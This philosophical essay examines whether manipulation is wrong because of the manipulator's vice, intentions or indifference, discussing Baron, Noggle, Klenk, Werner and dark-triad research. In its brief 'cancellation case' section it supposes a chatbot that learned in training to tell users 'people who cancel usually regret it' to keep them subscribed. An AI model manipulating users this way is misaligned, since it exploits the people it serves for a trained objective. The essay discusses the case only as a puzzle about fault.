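# Explaining the Wrongness of Manipulation by the Manipulator: Vice, Bad Faith and Indifference

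## What it means to explain manipulation's wrongness by the manipulator

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Suppose Tonya plans to move abroad and Irving wants her to stay. He could give her good reasons (persuasion) or threaten her with violence (coercion). He could also try manipulation. He might dwell on how lonely he will be until she feels guilty for wanting to leave (a guilt trip). He might praise her all week because he knows praise makes her obliging (flattery). Or he might let her see that he will sulk and drop her as a friend if she goes (emotional blackmail). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which uses the characters Irving and Tonya, lists ten tactics of this kind, including nagging and peer pressure.

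People who call Irving manipulative are usually criticising him. They may object to what he does to Tonya, the target, whom he means to influence. But some philosophers think the fault is Irving's vice, his intention to mislead, his bad faith, or his indifference to whether Tonya reasons well. These are manipulator-centred explanations, which hold that manipulation is wrong because of the manipulator's character, motives or attitude rather than its effect on the target. The debate is recent. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first recorded English use of "manipulation" in the psychological sense to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s.

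### Two questions

The identification question is which forms of influence count as manipulation. The evaluation question is what makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to defining manipulation as wrongful influence, which would answer both questions at once. As Jongepier and Klenk (2022) present his objection in *Online manipulation*, "they manipulate people" seems an informative answer to someone who wants to know what is wrong with social media, but it would tell them very little if "manipulate" already meant "influence wrongly". Wood also describes a politician whom people might well applaud for silencing a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have had security guards remove him.

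Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one view, the interrogator does something pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, but stronger considerations outweigh it. He should therefore have used a less objectionable method if he had one. On another view, there is only a presumption that manipulation is wrong, and in some settings it does not apply, so there is no wrong to outweigh. Misdirection in a game is a plausible example. A manipulator-centred explanation is compatible with both views because it only has to explain why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong.

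A philosopher can define manipulation by the manipulator's attitude without using that attitude to explain why manipulation is wrong. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's indifference to whether his method helps the target see her reasons, but holds that whether a given manipulation is wrong depends on the context.

### Three places to look

Someone answering the evaluation question can look at what happens to the target, what kind of method the manipulator uses, or what the manipulator is like and cares about.

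The obvious way to explain why manipulation is wrong is by its effects on the target. It often leaves people worse off, and it often interferes with their autonomy, their capacity to run their own lives. But suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, feels tempted to go back, and sticks to her decision only because Irving manipulates her. She is better off, and she does what she had resolved to do, yet it still seems that Irving should have helped her some other way if he could. This is harder to explain by harm than by autonomy. Those who appeal to autonomy can reply, perhaps rightly, that Irving undermines Tonya's autonomy briefly in order to support it in the long run.

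Explaining manipulation's wrongness by its method faces a different difficulty, because most of the suspect methods are innocent when some people use them. Wearing smart clothes to a job interview is an attempt to influence people without giving them reasons, but Cohen points out that we usually call it dressing appropriately. A manipulator's method can also be faultless. Klenk describes a politician who notices that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office, though she does not care about the environment at all. The voters have accepted a sound conclusion on good grounds. If she has manipulated them, as Klenk believes, it is hard to see what makes this manipulation except something about her. But one might disagree and call her only a hypocrite.

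The line between method and manipulator is also less sharp than it seems. Whether a person is using trickery, which seems to be a method, depends on what he believes. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) gives the most influential trickery account. It defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. On the usual reading, these are the ideals the manipulator accepts for his target, so the definition of the method already includes a fact about the manipulator.

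A pair of cases from Cohen suggests that motives alone do not determine whether someone manipulates. David tells Dina that she should go to a party because she will meet people there who are useful to her career. This is true and a good reason, but his motive is that Dina's friend, whom he hopes to win over, will come along. In one version, Dina had asked David whether she should go, and Cohen sees no manipulation. In the other, David approaches Dina, knowing that she is interested in him, and Cohen does see manipulation. The ulterior motive is the same in both. A defender of manipulator-centred explanations can answer that David's knowledge of Dina's interest differs between the cases, and that exploiting that interest is a fact about David. This answer is fair but incomplete, because Cohen's verdict also rests on who began the conversation, which is not a fact about anyone's character or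 attitude.

### The argument from unity

The most general argument for looking to the manipulator starts from the variety of manipulation. Noggle begins with eight cases, including a swindler who poses as a policeman, Iago working on Othello's jealousy, an advertiser who links a car with youth and sex appeal, and an adult who sulks until his friend gives in. In another, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Noggle asks what unites these cases and, if deceptive manipulation is wrong because it deceives, what is wrong with the rest.

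Most of the literature since then has sorted such cases into trickery and pressure. A trickster gets his target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief or unwarranted guilt. Pressure need not do this. In Klenk's example, Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat what he has made or he will hurt himself. Carola need not believe anything false, and if Mark means it, she now has a real reason to eat. Yet trickery and pressure are both called manipulation and attract much the same complaint. Cohen quotes Noggle's remark that this "cries out for explanation".

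One can set out the argument from unity like this:

1. Trickery and pressure are both manipulation, and people object to both in much the same way.
2. They work on the target by different means and need not leave her in the same condition.
3. Something should explain why they belong together.
4. Tricksters and people who apply pressure do share something, namely a way of regarding the person they are trying to move.

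Manipulators' conduct is probably manipulative and wrong because of something about the manipulators themselves. Marcia Baron proposes that what they share is a vice, manipulativeness, and Klenk proposes that it is indifference to whether the target sees good reasons.

This is an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the facts better than its rivals do. The inference's strength depends on how weak those rivals are, and this hypothesis has several.

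Trickery and pressure may have something in common on the target's side. In later work, Noggle argues that pressure succeeds as manipulation only when the target acts akratically, against her own judgement of what is best. On this view, giving in is a mistake, as a false belief is, and manipulation is the attempt to get people to make mistakes. The proposal fits someone who buys a vacuum cleaner to get rid of the salesman at the door and despises herself for it, but it fits Carola badly. Jongepier and Klenk point out that pressure often creates perfectly good reasons to yield, and that the person applying it may be counting on the target to respond to those reasons.

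In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, Radim Belohrad proposes a different common element, deception about the manipulator's intentions. But most lists of manipulative tactics include nagging, and a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide their intentions.

A more radical reply is to reject the third step, on the grounds that manipulation may have no single nature. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman holds that the word exhibits "combinatorial vagueness", meaning that many features bear on whether it applies, such as deceptiveness, pressure and play on non-rational impulses, but none is necessary or sufficient on its own. Others speak of family resemblance to a few clear cases. Jongepier and Klenk note that if manipulative acts share no necessary element, no single moral reason can count against them all. Sulking to get one's way might be wrong for one reason, flattering a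 client for another, and cheering up a friend by similar means might not be wrong at all.

Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) raises this consequence as an objection. It argues that people fairly uniformly respond to manipulation as a problematic form of influence, and that a mere list of features doesn't explain why. The objection has some force, but it depends on that uniformity, which is open to doubt. Cohen, who thinks the concept of manipulation is too loose to define, also denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He thinks the striking cases have given manipulation in general its bad reputation.

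The argument from unity would also have a gap even if every rival failed. Unity primarily concerns the identification question. All forgeries involve a false claim about origin, but why a particular forgery is wrong may depend on who loses money by it. Similarly, a shared attitude might make trickery and pressure both manipulation, while the wrong in each case has some other source. (Sophie Gibert, for one, denies that manipulation has any wrong of its own.) The argument from unity is a good reason to examine the manipulator, but showing that his state of mind makes the act wrong takes a further argument.

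### Acts, agents and characters

A wrong act, a culpable agent and a bad character are three different things. An act is wrong when a person ought not to do it. An agent is culpable when he deserves blame for a wrong, which takes more than having done or caused it. A bad character is a lasting disposition, which a single act may or may not reflect.

Whether an act is manipulative, how much the person is to blame for it, and whether that person has the trait of manipulativeness are separate questions. Small children manipulate their parents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their youth may reduce their blame without making the behaviour any less manipulative. The same may hold for people with certain personality disorders. A considerate man who guilt-trips his sister once during a bad week is culpable for it, but that does not mean he has the trait of manipulativeness.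 Someone who has the trait may go a day without manipulating anybody, perhaps for lack of opportunity.

Writers on manipulation do not always distinguish the three. Noggle asks what makes non-deceptive manipulation wrong, and a few lines later promises to show why all manipulative action is "morally blameworthy". The difference is especially important for manipulator-centred explanations. People ordinarily use motives and character to judge how much to blame someone, or what to think of him. Manipulator-centred explanations claim that motives and character also bear on whether the act was wrong.

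Fault comes in degrees, and criminal lawyers commonly distinguish four. A single example, a father's remark about his weak heart, can illustrate them all.

- **Intention.** A person intends a result when he aims at it, for its own sake or as a means. The father brings up his heart so that his daughter will feel too guilty to emigrate.
- **Knowledge.** He is practically certain that the result will follow, though he does not aim at it. She has asked about the family's medical history, and he answers truthfully, certain that she will feel guilty.
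- **Recklessness.** He is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead. He wants some sympathy, sees that the remark may well frighten her out of a plan she has thought through, and makes it anyway.
- **Negligence.** He fails to notice or guard against a risk that he should have noticed. He chats about his heart on the eve of her flight, and it never crosses his mind how she will take it.

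A manipulator can intend one part of an act and be reckless about another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron thinks a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it. He need not be aware of this aim. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this.

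Klenk uses "negligence" in a different, technical sense. His negligent manipulator chooses a means of influence for its effect, not because it tends to reveal reasons. "Indifference" is a better name for this. It is not a fifth level of fault, because a person can be indifferent in Klenk's sense while knowing exactly what his method will do.

### The cancellation case

A woman is about to cancel a subscription when she receives the message "people who cancel usually regret it". She believes it and keeps the subscription.

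Four speakers might say this sentence to the woman. A sincere adviser believes it on decent evidence and says it because it bears on the decision. A liar believes it is false and wants her to think it is true. A salesperson does not know or care whether it is true and says it because customers who hear it tend to stay. A chatbot was rewarded in training for retaining subscribers and now produces the sentence at moments like this one.

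If the wording, the truth or falsity of the sentence and the woman's response are the same in all four cases, anyone who explains the wrong purely by what happens to her must judge the cases alike. Lying is a different method from advising, as a philosopher who explains the wrong by the method might object, but only the speaker's beliefs and aims make it different.

The human speakers are fairly easy to classify. The liar intends a false belief. The salesperson is reckless about the truth, at least if it has occurred to him that the sentence may be false. He resembles the bullshitter described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who talks without regard for whether what he says is true. Klenk draws a parallel between bullshitting and manipulation. The adviser is not at fault unless she should have noticed that her evidence was weak, in which case she is negligent but still sincere.

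None of the four levels obviously applies to the chatbot. Cardiff University describes a simpler system with the same feature, in which a program shows two versions of a web page to random visitors and automatically keeps whichever works better. The designer wanted only a good page, but the program may settle on one that exploits visitors without anyone having intended it. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* treats the influencer's manipulative behaviour and the target's manipulated behaviour as needing separate accounts, and that distinction may help here. If the second can occur without the first, the woman who kept her subscription may have been manipulated even though no one, and nothing, behaved manipulatively towards her.

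## Manipulativeness as a vice of character

The salesperson in the cancellation case tries to influence one customer on one occasion. If he also flatters his manager, sulks until his wife changes her plans, and lets his friends believe that a refusal will wound him, people will call him manipulative. In *Manipulativeness*, Baron (2003) focuses on this trait rather than on manipulation itself, and asks what makes it a vice, both in egregious cases and in forms that some people regard as virtuous.

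### The mean and its two vices

Baron borrows her model from Aristotle, for whom a virtue of character governs some sphere of life, such as fear, anger or spending, and lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. A good-tempered person gets angry with the right people, over the right things and for the right length of time. The mean is therefore not always a moderate amount, since some occasions call for fury and others for no anger at all. A person can also go to excess in anger in several ways, such as flaring up too soon or taking it out on the wrong person.

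Baron is concerned with influence over other people's conduct. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she describes manipulativeness as an excess in how far one tries to influence others, and in how, when, with whom and for what ends one does it. The father who doesn't want his daughter to emigrate could go wrong in any of these respects. He might raise the subject at every meal. He might play on her guilt instead of talking to her about the job abroad, or wait until the night before her flight. He might pressure her because she has always found it hard to refuse him, though he would never try it with her brother. He might do this only because he wants someone to drive him to the shops.

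The vice at the other extreme is a failure to influence people when one should. Baron's examples are withholding advice that might help someone and letting a guest drive home drunk. The host fails his guest even if he thinks he is respecting the guest's choices. So a manipulative person can't reform simply by leaving everyone alone.

English has no settled name for the virtue in between. Someone who has it tells a friend once, plainly, that the lease she is about to sign is bad, and then lets her sign it. The same person will also take a drunk guest's car keys to stop him from driving.

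People can be hard to place on a single line between the two vices. Imagine a mother who never tells her son what she thinks of his fiancée but keeps him busy whenever the fiancée is in town. She counsels too little and arranges too much, so she seems to belong at both ends. Aristotle faced a similar problem with money, since his spendthrift gives too much and takes too little. He judged giving and taking separately, and Baron can do the same with counsel and arranging. But then the mother's manipulativeness looks more like the wrong kind of influence than too much of it.

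### The trait and the single act

On the Aristotelian view, a vice shapes what a person notices, wants and feels, and what he takes to be permissible, as well as how he tends to act. Someone can therefore do something often without having the corresponding vice. A spy, for example, may deceive people every working day without being dishonest.

When a colleague mentions that her mother is ill, a manipulative man may be sorry to hear it, but he also notices that she will be easier to persuade this week. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes manipulators as treating reasons as "causal levers", and he sees the illness as one. He wants her to make a particular decision and doesn't much mind whether it is really hers. He is pleased with himself if the plan works, and annoyed rather than ashamed if she sees through it. If challenged, he will probably say that everybody does it, or that she would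 have agreed anyway.

Patricia Greenspan (2003) describes someone like this, an administrator who characteristically seeks colleagues' agreement on serious matters by catching them just before a class, while showing agitation that others easily pick up. His colleagues eventually learn to discount the performance, but Greenspan thinks they still have a complaint, because he has put a distraction into their deliberations even if they have the self-control to dismiss it. The example also shows how the parts of the trait fit together, since the administrator has noticed when people are least able to think and sees nothing wrong in choosing that moment.

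Manipulativeness does not require selfishness. Kate Manne's *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* (2012) discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness. She engineers a love affair and convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. Manne finds this creepy. She distinguishes manipulative behaviour from Machiavellian behaviour, which involves dark and ulterior motives, and from malign behaviour, which undermines the target's interests. Amélie has no dark motive and means no harm. On Manne's view, her fault lies in her attitude towards other people, whom she sees roughly as playthings.

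In Baron's terms, Amélie goes wrong in how she influences people and in whom she chooses to influence. She works in secret on near strangers and has no grounds to presume they would welcome it. A surprise party is just as secret, but the friends who organise one usually know that the guest of honour likes parties. Manne's explanation depends on a theory of well-being on which a good thing such as love benefits someone only if she is willing to have it, and to have it in this way. One can reject that theory and still accept Manne's description of Amélie's attitude.

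Noggle remarks that people who would never assault or steal from one another often manipulate their friends and loved ones. If he is right, either the vice of manipulativeness is extremely common or a single manipulative act is weak evidence of it. The second seems more plausible, since there are conditions between virtue and vice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* mentions two of them, continence and incontinence. The continent person feels a temptation and resists it, while the incontinent person knows better and gives in. The considerate man who guilt-trips his sister during a bad week is incontinent on that occasion. If he had the vice, he would not have seen anything to resist. Whether he feels ashamed the next day, admits what he did and lets her decide again is better evidence of his character.

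This is a problem for the view that manipulation is wrong because it expresses a vice. The brother lacks the vice, so his act does not express it, yet his sister has much the same complaint against him as she would have against a habitual manipulator. One might answer that his act is wrong because it is what a manipulative person would characteristically do, but that answer depends on a controversial virtue-ethical criterion of right action. The wrongness of the acts might instead explain the badness of the trait. Perhaps manipulativeness is a vice because it disposes people to treat others in ways that are independently wrong, much as cruelty is a vice partly because suffering is bad.

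People may even confuse the wrongness of manipulative acts with the badness of manipulative character. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, suggests that people typically understand "manipulation" in a highly moralised way because they regard manipulativeness as a bad trait. If so, some innocent acts of influence may look wrong only because they resemble what a bad person does.

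### Robbers, pests and manipulators

The most common objection to Baron's account is that it doesn't distinguish manipulation from other kinds of excessive influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two counterexamples. One is coercion, which is clearly an excess of influence. The other is someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she doesn't want to hear them.

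For a case of the second kind, suppose Rosa's brother sends her a well-sourced article about her diet every morning, although she has asked him to stop. The arguments are good, he would drop any she refuted, and he hides nothing. He is pestering her to excess, but he is not manipulating her.

Some pests manipulate people by wearing them down, as Rosa's brother does if he nags her until she is too tired to resist changing her diet. But if the ninth article convinces her, he has intruded on her without manipulating her.

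Baron has a partial defence, because she was writing about the trait and did not attempt to define manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk report that she thinks manipulation is "too varied" to have core cases. But the objection also applies to the evaluation question. If the robber, the pest and the manipulator all have the same vice, that vice cannot explain what is wrong with manipulation in particular. This should trouble anyone who thinks that being manipulated is a different insult from being pestered, though not a philosopher who thinks that manipulation has no wrong of its own.

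I think the best reply is to add a specific kind of influence to the vice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests combining Baron's insights with an account like Klenk's. On the combined account, a manipulative person is disposed to overreach in influencing others, using means chosen for their effect, whether or not they help those people see their own reasons. Rosa's brother no longer counts as manipulative, because he cares whether his articles are relevant to the question.

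The robber is harder to exclude. He also picks his method for its effect and has no interest in his victim's reasoning, so the hybrid must add that manipulation falls short of coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver put the boundary where the incentives become so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist. Severe emotional blackmail will fall close to this boundary, which seems about right.

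Each half of the hybrid account corrects the other. Indifference to revealing reasons is not enough to make someone a manipulator, or an applicant who wears a smart suit to an interview would be one. He does not overreach, because interviewers expect a suit and can allow for it. The same goes for someone who cheers up a friend by steering the conversation towards pleasant things.

However, "excess" here just means doing more than one ought to, or doing it in a way one ought not to. To judge that the suit is acceptable but flattering a lonely widow for her money is not, one already needs a view about how people may influence each other. Aristotle would say that a person of practical wisdom sees this in the particular case. That may be true, but it does not explain what she sees. The hybrid describes manipulative people well, but it explains why their acts are wrong only if something else explains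 where excess begins.

### Measuring the trait

Psychologists have mostly studied manipulativeness under the name Machiavellianism. Richard Christie and Florence Geis introduced the trait in a 1970 book, with a scale that measures how far people agree with statements in the spirit of Machiavelli. Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams later grouped it with narcissism and psychopathy as the "dark triad", three overlapping traits studied in the general population as well as in clinics and prisons. Two short questionnaires now dominate this research: the Dirty Dozen, with four items for each trait, and the Short Dark Triad, with nine.

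*Measuring the dark triad* (Knitter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) combined data from eleven North American studies of the Short Dark Triad and five of the Dirty Dozen to see whether the items measure three distinct traits. The usual statistical models could not account for the correlations between items. Machiavellianism overlapped with psychopathy, particularly on items about revenge, and the researchers conclude that the Short Dark Triad needs revised items.

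Earlier studies had also found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy overlap. In one, the two traits correlated at .58, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In another, the two factors shared nearly 80% of their variance, though the figure falls to between 18% and 24% with a newer questionnaire that uses different Machiavellianism items and adds sadism as a fourth trait. The overlap is awkward for the theory, which describes Machiavellians as self-controlled and psychopaths as impulsive. Some critics argue that no existing Machiavellianism scale matches experts' descriptions of the trait.

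It is unclear whether manipulativeness sets Machiavellians apart. Knitter and colleagues list manipulative tendencies among the features specific to Machiavellianism, but *The Indirect Relationship Between Religious Practices and Egoism at Work* (2025) lists manipulativeness among the attributes common to all three traits. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (2025) divides Machiavellianism into agency, antagonism and planfulness. Only antagonism sounds like a moral failing, and the two short questionnaires cannot measure it separately because they give a single score for each trait.

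The scores do have some connection with conduct. In *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity* (2026), Machiavellianism correlated at .43 with past malevolent creativity (thinking up original ways to harm people), more strongly than either of the other two traits did. But the participants reported both their traits and their past behaviour, so a willingness to admit to bad things could account for part of the correlation.

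Manipulative people, at least those who score high on these scales, tend to be slightly worse than others at reading people. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025) pooled ten studies of Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what other people think and feel. It found a correlation of −.089 (95% confidence interval −.145 to −.032), which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. This doesn't count against treating manipulativeness as a vice, since a person can constantly look for ways to manipulate others and be bad at finding them.

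The scales are also imperfect measures of the vice for other reasons. A low score could belong to someone with the virtue or to the host who lets his guest drive home drunk. Amélie would probably score low too, since she is neither cynical nor callous. A prisoner who agrees that most people can't be trusted may score high for accurately describing his wing. And a score compares a person with other people rather than with how people ought to behave. If nearly everyone manipulated too much, someone with an average score could still have the vice.

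### Manipulation by people with little power

The prisoner's case raises a more general worry that people mostly call those with little power "manipulative". Some of the evidence comes from psychiatry. According to *From Gendered Diagnosis to Community Care* (2026), about three women are diagnosed with borderline personality disorder in clinical settings for every man, although community surveys find a much smaller difference. Nurses and other clinicians often describe these patients as manipulative. *How people diagnosed with borderline personality disorder experience relationships to oneself* (2022) cites an earlier survey in which 140 clinicians took this view of the patients' behaviour, but adds that better evidence about treatment may since have changed some minds.

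These studies examine what staff believe, so they do not establish whether the patients manipulate people more than others do. They do suggest that a judgement of character accompanies the diagnosis, and that in clinics it falls disproportionately on women. A nurse who has come to expect manipulation may then interpret a plea for help as manipulative.

Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that some patients with personality disorders manipulate consistently and frequently as part of the disorder. But he also says that manipulation can be seen as a normal response to incarceration, a low-key way for prisoners to fight back against a system that has taken away their freedom.

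By contrast, powerful people are often not called manipulative. Greenspan notes that popular books commend manipulation as a skill for managing people. She also mentions a man who selectively shows women approval when they take supportive roles, without realising it. He may be shaping their behaviour more effectively than any of them could shape his, but few people would call him manipulative.

Baron's account could make this bias worse. Whether someone's influence is excessive depends on how much influence she is entitled to. If people think that a wife or a prisoner should have very little say, almost any attempt at influence will look excessive to them. This is a reason to apply the account carefully, but it does not show that the account is false, since a defender can say that these people are wrong about how much say a wife should have.

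Greenspan gives the most useful account of when it is acceptable for someone in a subordinate position to manipulate. She thinks the target's complaint against manipulation is about unfair terms of social exchange, something like price-fixing. The complaint loses its force if the terms were already unfair, and she calls manipulation that makes up for such unfairness "compensatory". Suppose an employee has a sound proposal, but her boss rejects anything he recognises as a woman's idea. She drops hints until he thinks of the proposal himself. He can't very well complain that she denied him an open discussion, because he had already refused her one.

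This defence answers only the boss's complaint. If the employee also misleads a colleague who has always dealt fairly with her, the colleague still has a complaint. Weakness does not excuse everything either. Under the heading of "the tyranny of the weak", Greenspan describes people who leave someone to choose between putting up with abuse and responding in a way that will look aggressive to a sympathetic group. She also observes that flattery can show that the flatterer has too little self-respect, whether or not the person flattered has any complaint. So a manipulator may have a fault even when she has not wronged her target.

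Manipulation in such a position can be apt or merely excusable. On Baron's account, the right way to influence someone presumably depends on what ways are available. If the boss would ignore an open request, a person of good judgement might well hint instead, in which case the employee needs no excuse for hinting. A prisoner who plays two officers off against each other and gets the decent one disciplined does need an excuse, and his confinement may provide part of one.

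One would have to see how each of them acts when their circumstances change to know whether they have the vice. If the employee moves to a fairer boss and starts saying what she thinks, she was never a manipulative person. But if she keeps dropping hints out of habit, including to a husband who would gladly have listened, she has acquired the trait, and her old boss is partly responsible.

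## The intention to lead someone astray

The considerate man who guilt-trips his sister during a bad week has no vice for his act to express, but he does intend to make her feel guiltier than he thinks she has reason to feel. Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation by this kind of intention. The manipulator tries to make his target fall short of what he considers ideal for her. The account can therefore apply to a single act by a person of any character.

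### Three levers

Noggle compares the manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings, and the manipulator tries to move at least one lever away from them, or further away than it already is.

Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to those relevant to her decision. A liar tries to give his target a false belief, while someone who floods her with true but irrelevant facts tries to make her attend to the wrong things. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Satan therefore manipulates Christ by reminding him of his hunger during a fast, even though Christ knows what Satan is doing. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that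 she may lose her job to make her anxious and therefore easier to bully. Jill may have good reason to be anxious, but Jack knows that her job has nothing to do with the holidays.

A good friend moves these levers too, so whether the influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which someone tries to move them. Suppose you describe starving children vividly so that a friend will give their suffering the weight you think it deserves. Noggle calls this counselling, though it works on her feelings. The same description would be manipulative if it came from a fundraiser who thought your friend had already given as much as she should.

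Noggle explains why manipulation is wrong by appealing to the purpose of these ideals. Any rational agent aims to believe what is true, reason from what is relevant and act on her conclusions, and fitting emotions are part of her life as a moral agent. Trying to thwart these aims treats her as less than a person. On this account, manipulation is always pro tanto wrong. Noggle rejects the explanation that manipulation breaks an implicit contract among people in general, because nobody could enforce a contract whose breaches are so hard to detect.

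### Whose ideals count

People often disagree about what is ideal, such as whether a woman should be angry or merely disappointed when her boss promotes someone else. Noggle doubts that every such question has an objective answer. He uses the influencer's answer rather than the target's, for two reasons.

Noggle compares manipulation to lying. A man who says that the bank is shut while believing that it is open is lying, even if it turns out to be shut. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but not lying. Noggle thinks manipulation works the same way, except that the manipulator tries to make someone fall short of an ideal rather than believe something false.

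The other reason is practical. An influencer may not know what his target considers ideal, or what really is ideal, but he can know what he thinks is ideal. Noggle sees little sense in prohibiting manipulation if people cannot tell when they are doing it.

Neither reason is decisive. Werner (2024) points out in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that one could hold that a lie must be false as well as insincere, in which case the man outside the bank only tried to lie. The practical argument also faces a practical objection from Manne, that a standard only the influencer can check leaves everyone else guessing. Noggle largely concedes this. To know whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, we would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected his action to have. Noggle concludes that we should mostly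 teach people to feel guilty about their own manipulation instead of punishing one another for it. But this assumes that people can recognize their own intentions, and Manne's Joan, who gives extravagant gifts, apparently cannot.

Noggle's definition is also in tension with his explanation of the wrong. He says that leading people away from these conditions is wrong because "the conditions are in fact ideal", but on his definition they need only be ideal in the manipulator's opinion. A father might think his daughter ought to be ashamed of her divorce, but joke her out of her shame because he wants lively company at dinner. He is leading her away from his ideal and probably towards the right one. Noggle can reply that the wrong lies in the attempt, just as it is wrong to fire at someone with a gun that one mistakenly believes is loaded. This reply still explains the wrong by reference to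 the manipulator, but it works only if he thinks he is leading his target astray.

### The racist, Maria, the principal and Egon

Some of the worst influencers don't intend to lead anyone astray. Noggle considers a racist who incites racial fear and sincerely believes that his listeners ought to be afraid. Noggle denies that this man acts manipulatively, though he adds that a sincere racist may be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to be one. He likewise considers children selfish, but not manipulative, when they sulk because they really believe that their wishes matter more than other people's.

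Maria, an example of Barnhill's that Werner discusses, is an extreme narcissist. She has no opinion about what is rationally or morally ideal for other people, so she cannot try to move them away from what she thinks is ideal. On Noggle's account, then, she never manipulates anyone, however much she flatters people or plays on their guilt.

Werner adds the example of a school principal who believes that a student from an oppressed group ought to fear his own group's power. He speaks to her with elaborate condescension to frighten her. In one version, he also wants to stop her from thinking clearly, because he believes that ideally she would obey without thinking.

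Werner's most extreme character is Egon, who values only the satisfaction of his own desires. Unlike Maria, he has firm views about what is ideal for others. He thinks that their beliefs, desires and emotions are as they should be when they serve him. Noggle's account then seems to acquit him:

1. Egon manipulates someone only if he tries to move her away from what he takes to be ideal for her.
2. He takes her ideal state to be whatever serves him.
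3. When he deceives her or plays on her emotions, he is trying to get her into a state that serves him.
4. So he is moving her towards what he takes to be ideal for her, and he is not manipulating her.

Werner regards Egon as the far end of a spectrum that includes ordinary self-serving bias, which is a reason not to dismiss him as too disordered to be a useful test case. On Noggle's account, a salesman who has talked himself into believing that everybody needs the extended warranty is not manipulating his customers, while a colleague who makes the same pitch with private doubts may be. It seems backwards that the more self-absorbed people are, the less often they count as manipulative on this account.

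Noggle has a partial defence. Werner distinguishes disagreement about general ideals, such as whether beliefs should be true, from disagreement about how to apply them. Noggle's worry is mainly about application, so he could hold the general ideals fixed and leave only their application to the influencer. Egon would then manipulate people whenever he lied to them, even if he thought they ought to believe the lies, because he would be trying to give them beliefs he knew to be false. The principal who tries to stop his student from thinking would also count as manipulating the student. But the defence fails where the influencer misapplies an ideal. If Egon believes that people should feel guilty whenever they disappoint him, making them feel guilty for disappointing him would not count as manipulation.

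Werner thinks the account also produces false positives. Egon sometimes can't suppress his sympathy and gives someone honest help, although he believes it leads her away from her ideal state. The principal sometimes encourages the student he would rather keep uneducated, out of professional habit. It would be odd to call either of them manipulative. These cases are less persuasive than Egon's deceptions. If the principal praises an essay he thinks is worthless, "flattery" seems the right word even if the essay is excellent. If he marks it fairly out of habit, he is not trying to lead the student astray, and Noggle's account requires an attempt.

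### Taking up the target's point of view

Werner attributes the problem to an ambiguity in the phrase "ideal for the target", which contains two requirements for the influencer. He must judge by ideals he really accepts (the endorsement requirement), and he must judge what is good for the target, which means putting himself in her position to some extent (the identification requirement).

Suppose the father whose daughter wants to emigrate tries to meet both. If he imagines himself in her place but keeps his own dislike of travel, he will conclude that nobody should want to go, which tells him little about her. If he imagines having all her tastes, values and commitments, he judges by her ideals, and the account becomes the target-centred one that Noggle rejected. Noggle does not say where between these extremes the father should stop. So the account gives poor guidance even to a conscientious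 influencer who follows Noggle's advice to examine his own intentions.

Werner compares views like Egon's to a biography of David Hume that matches nothing in Hume's life but much in the author's own youth. We would doubt that such a book was about Hume. Werner argues that we likewise cannot tell whether someone's beliefs are about what is good for the target without judging how plausible those beliefs are. If so, the account cannot remain neutral about whether the influencer's ideals are valid.

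This only partly brings back the objective standards that Noggle wanted to avoid. A biography can be wrong on nearly every page and still be about Hume if its author was trying to get Hume right. A mother who gives her sick son a useless herbal remedy is wrong about what is good for him, but she would change her mind if she saw him getting worse. Egon's view of what is good for other people changes only when his own needs do. We can tell these cases apart by asking what each person's view responds to, without first settling what is good for the target. Noggle could therefore count influence as counselling only if the influencer's view responds to facts about the target, a condition that neither Egon nor Maria would meet.

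The principal would pass, however. His opinion that the student should be afraid responds to a fact about her, namely the group she belongs to, and he might hold it even if he gained nothing from it. To exclude him, we have to say that he ignores her interests or denies her standing to reason for herself, and he would reject these moral judgements. Werner's own sketch of identification includes standards of this kind. An influencer should allow for differences between the target's situation and his own, recognise the limits of his knowledge, and be willing to discuss her reasons openly with her.

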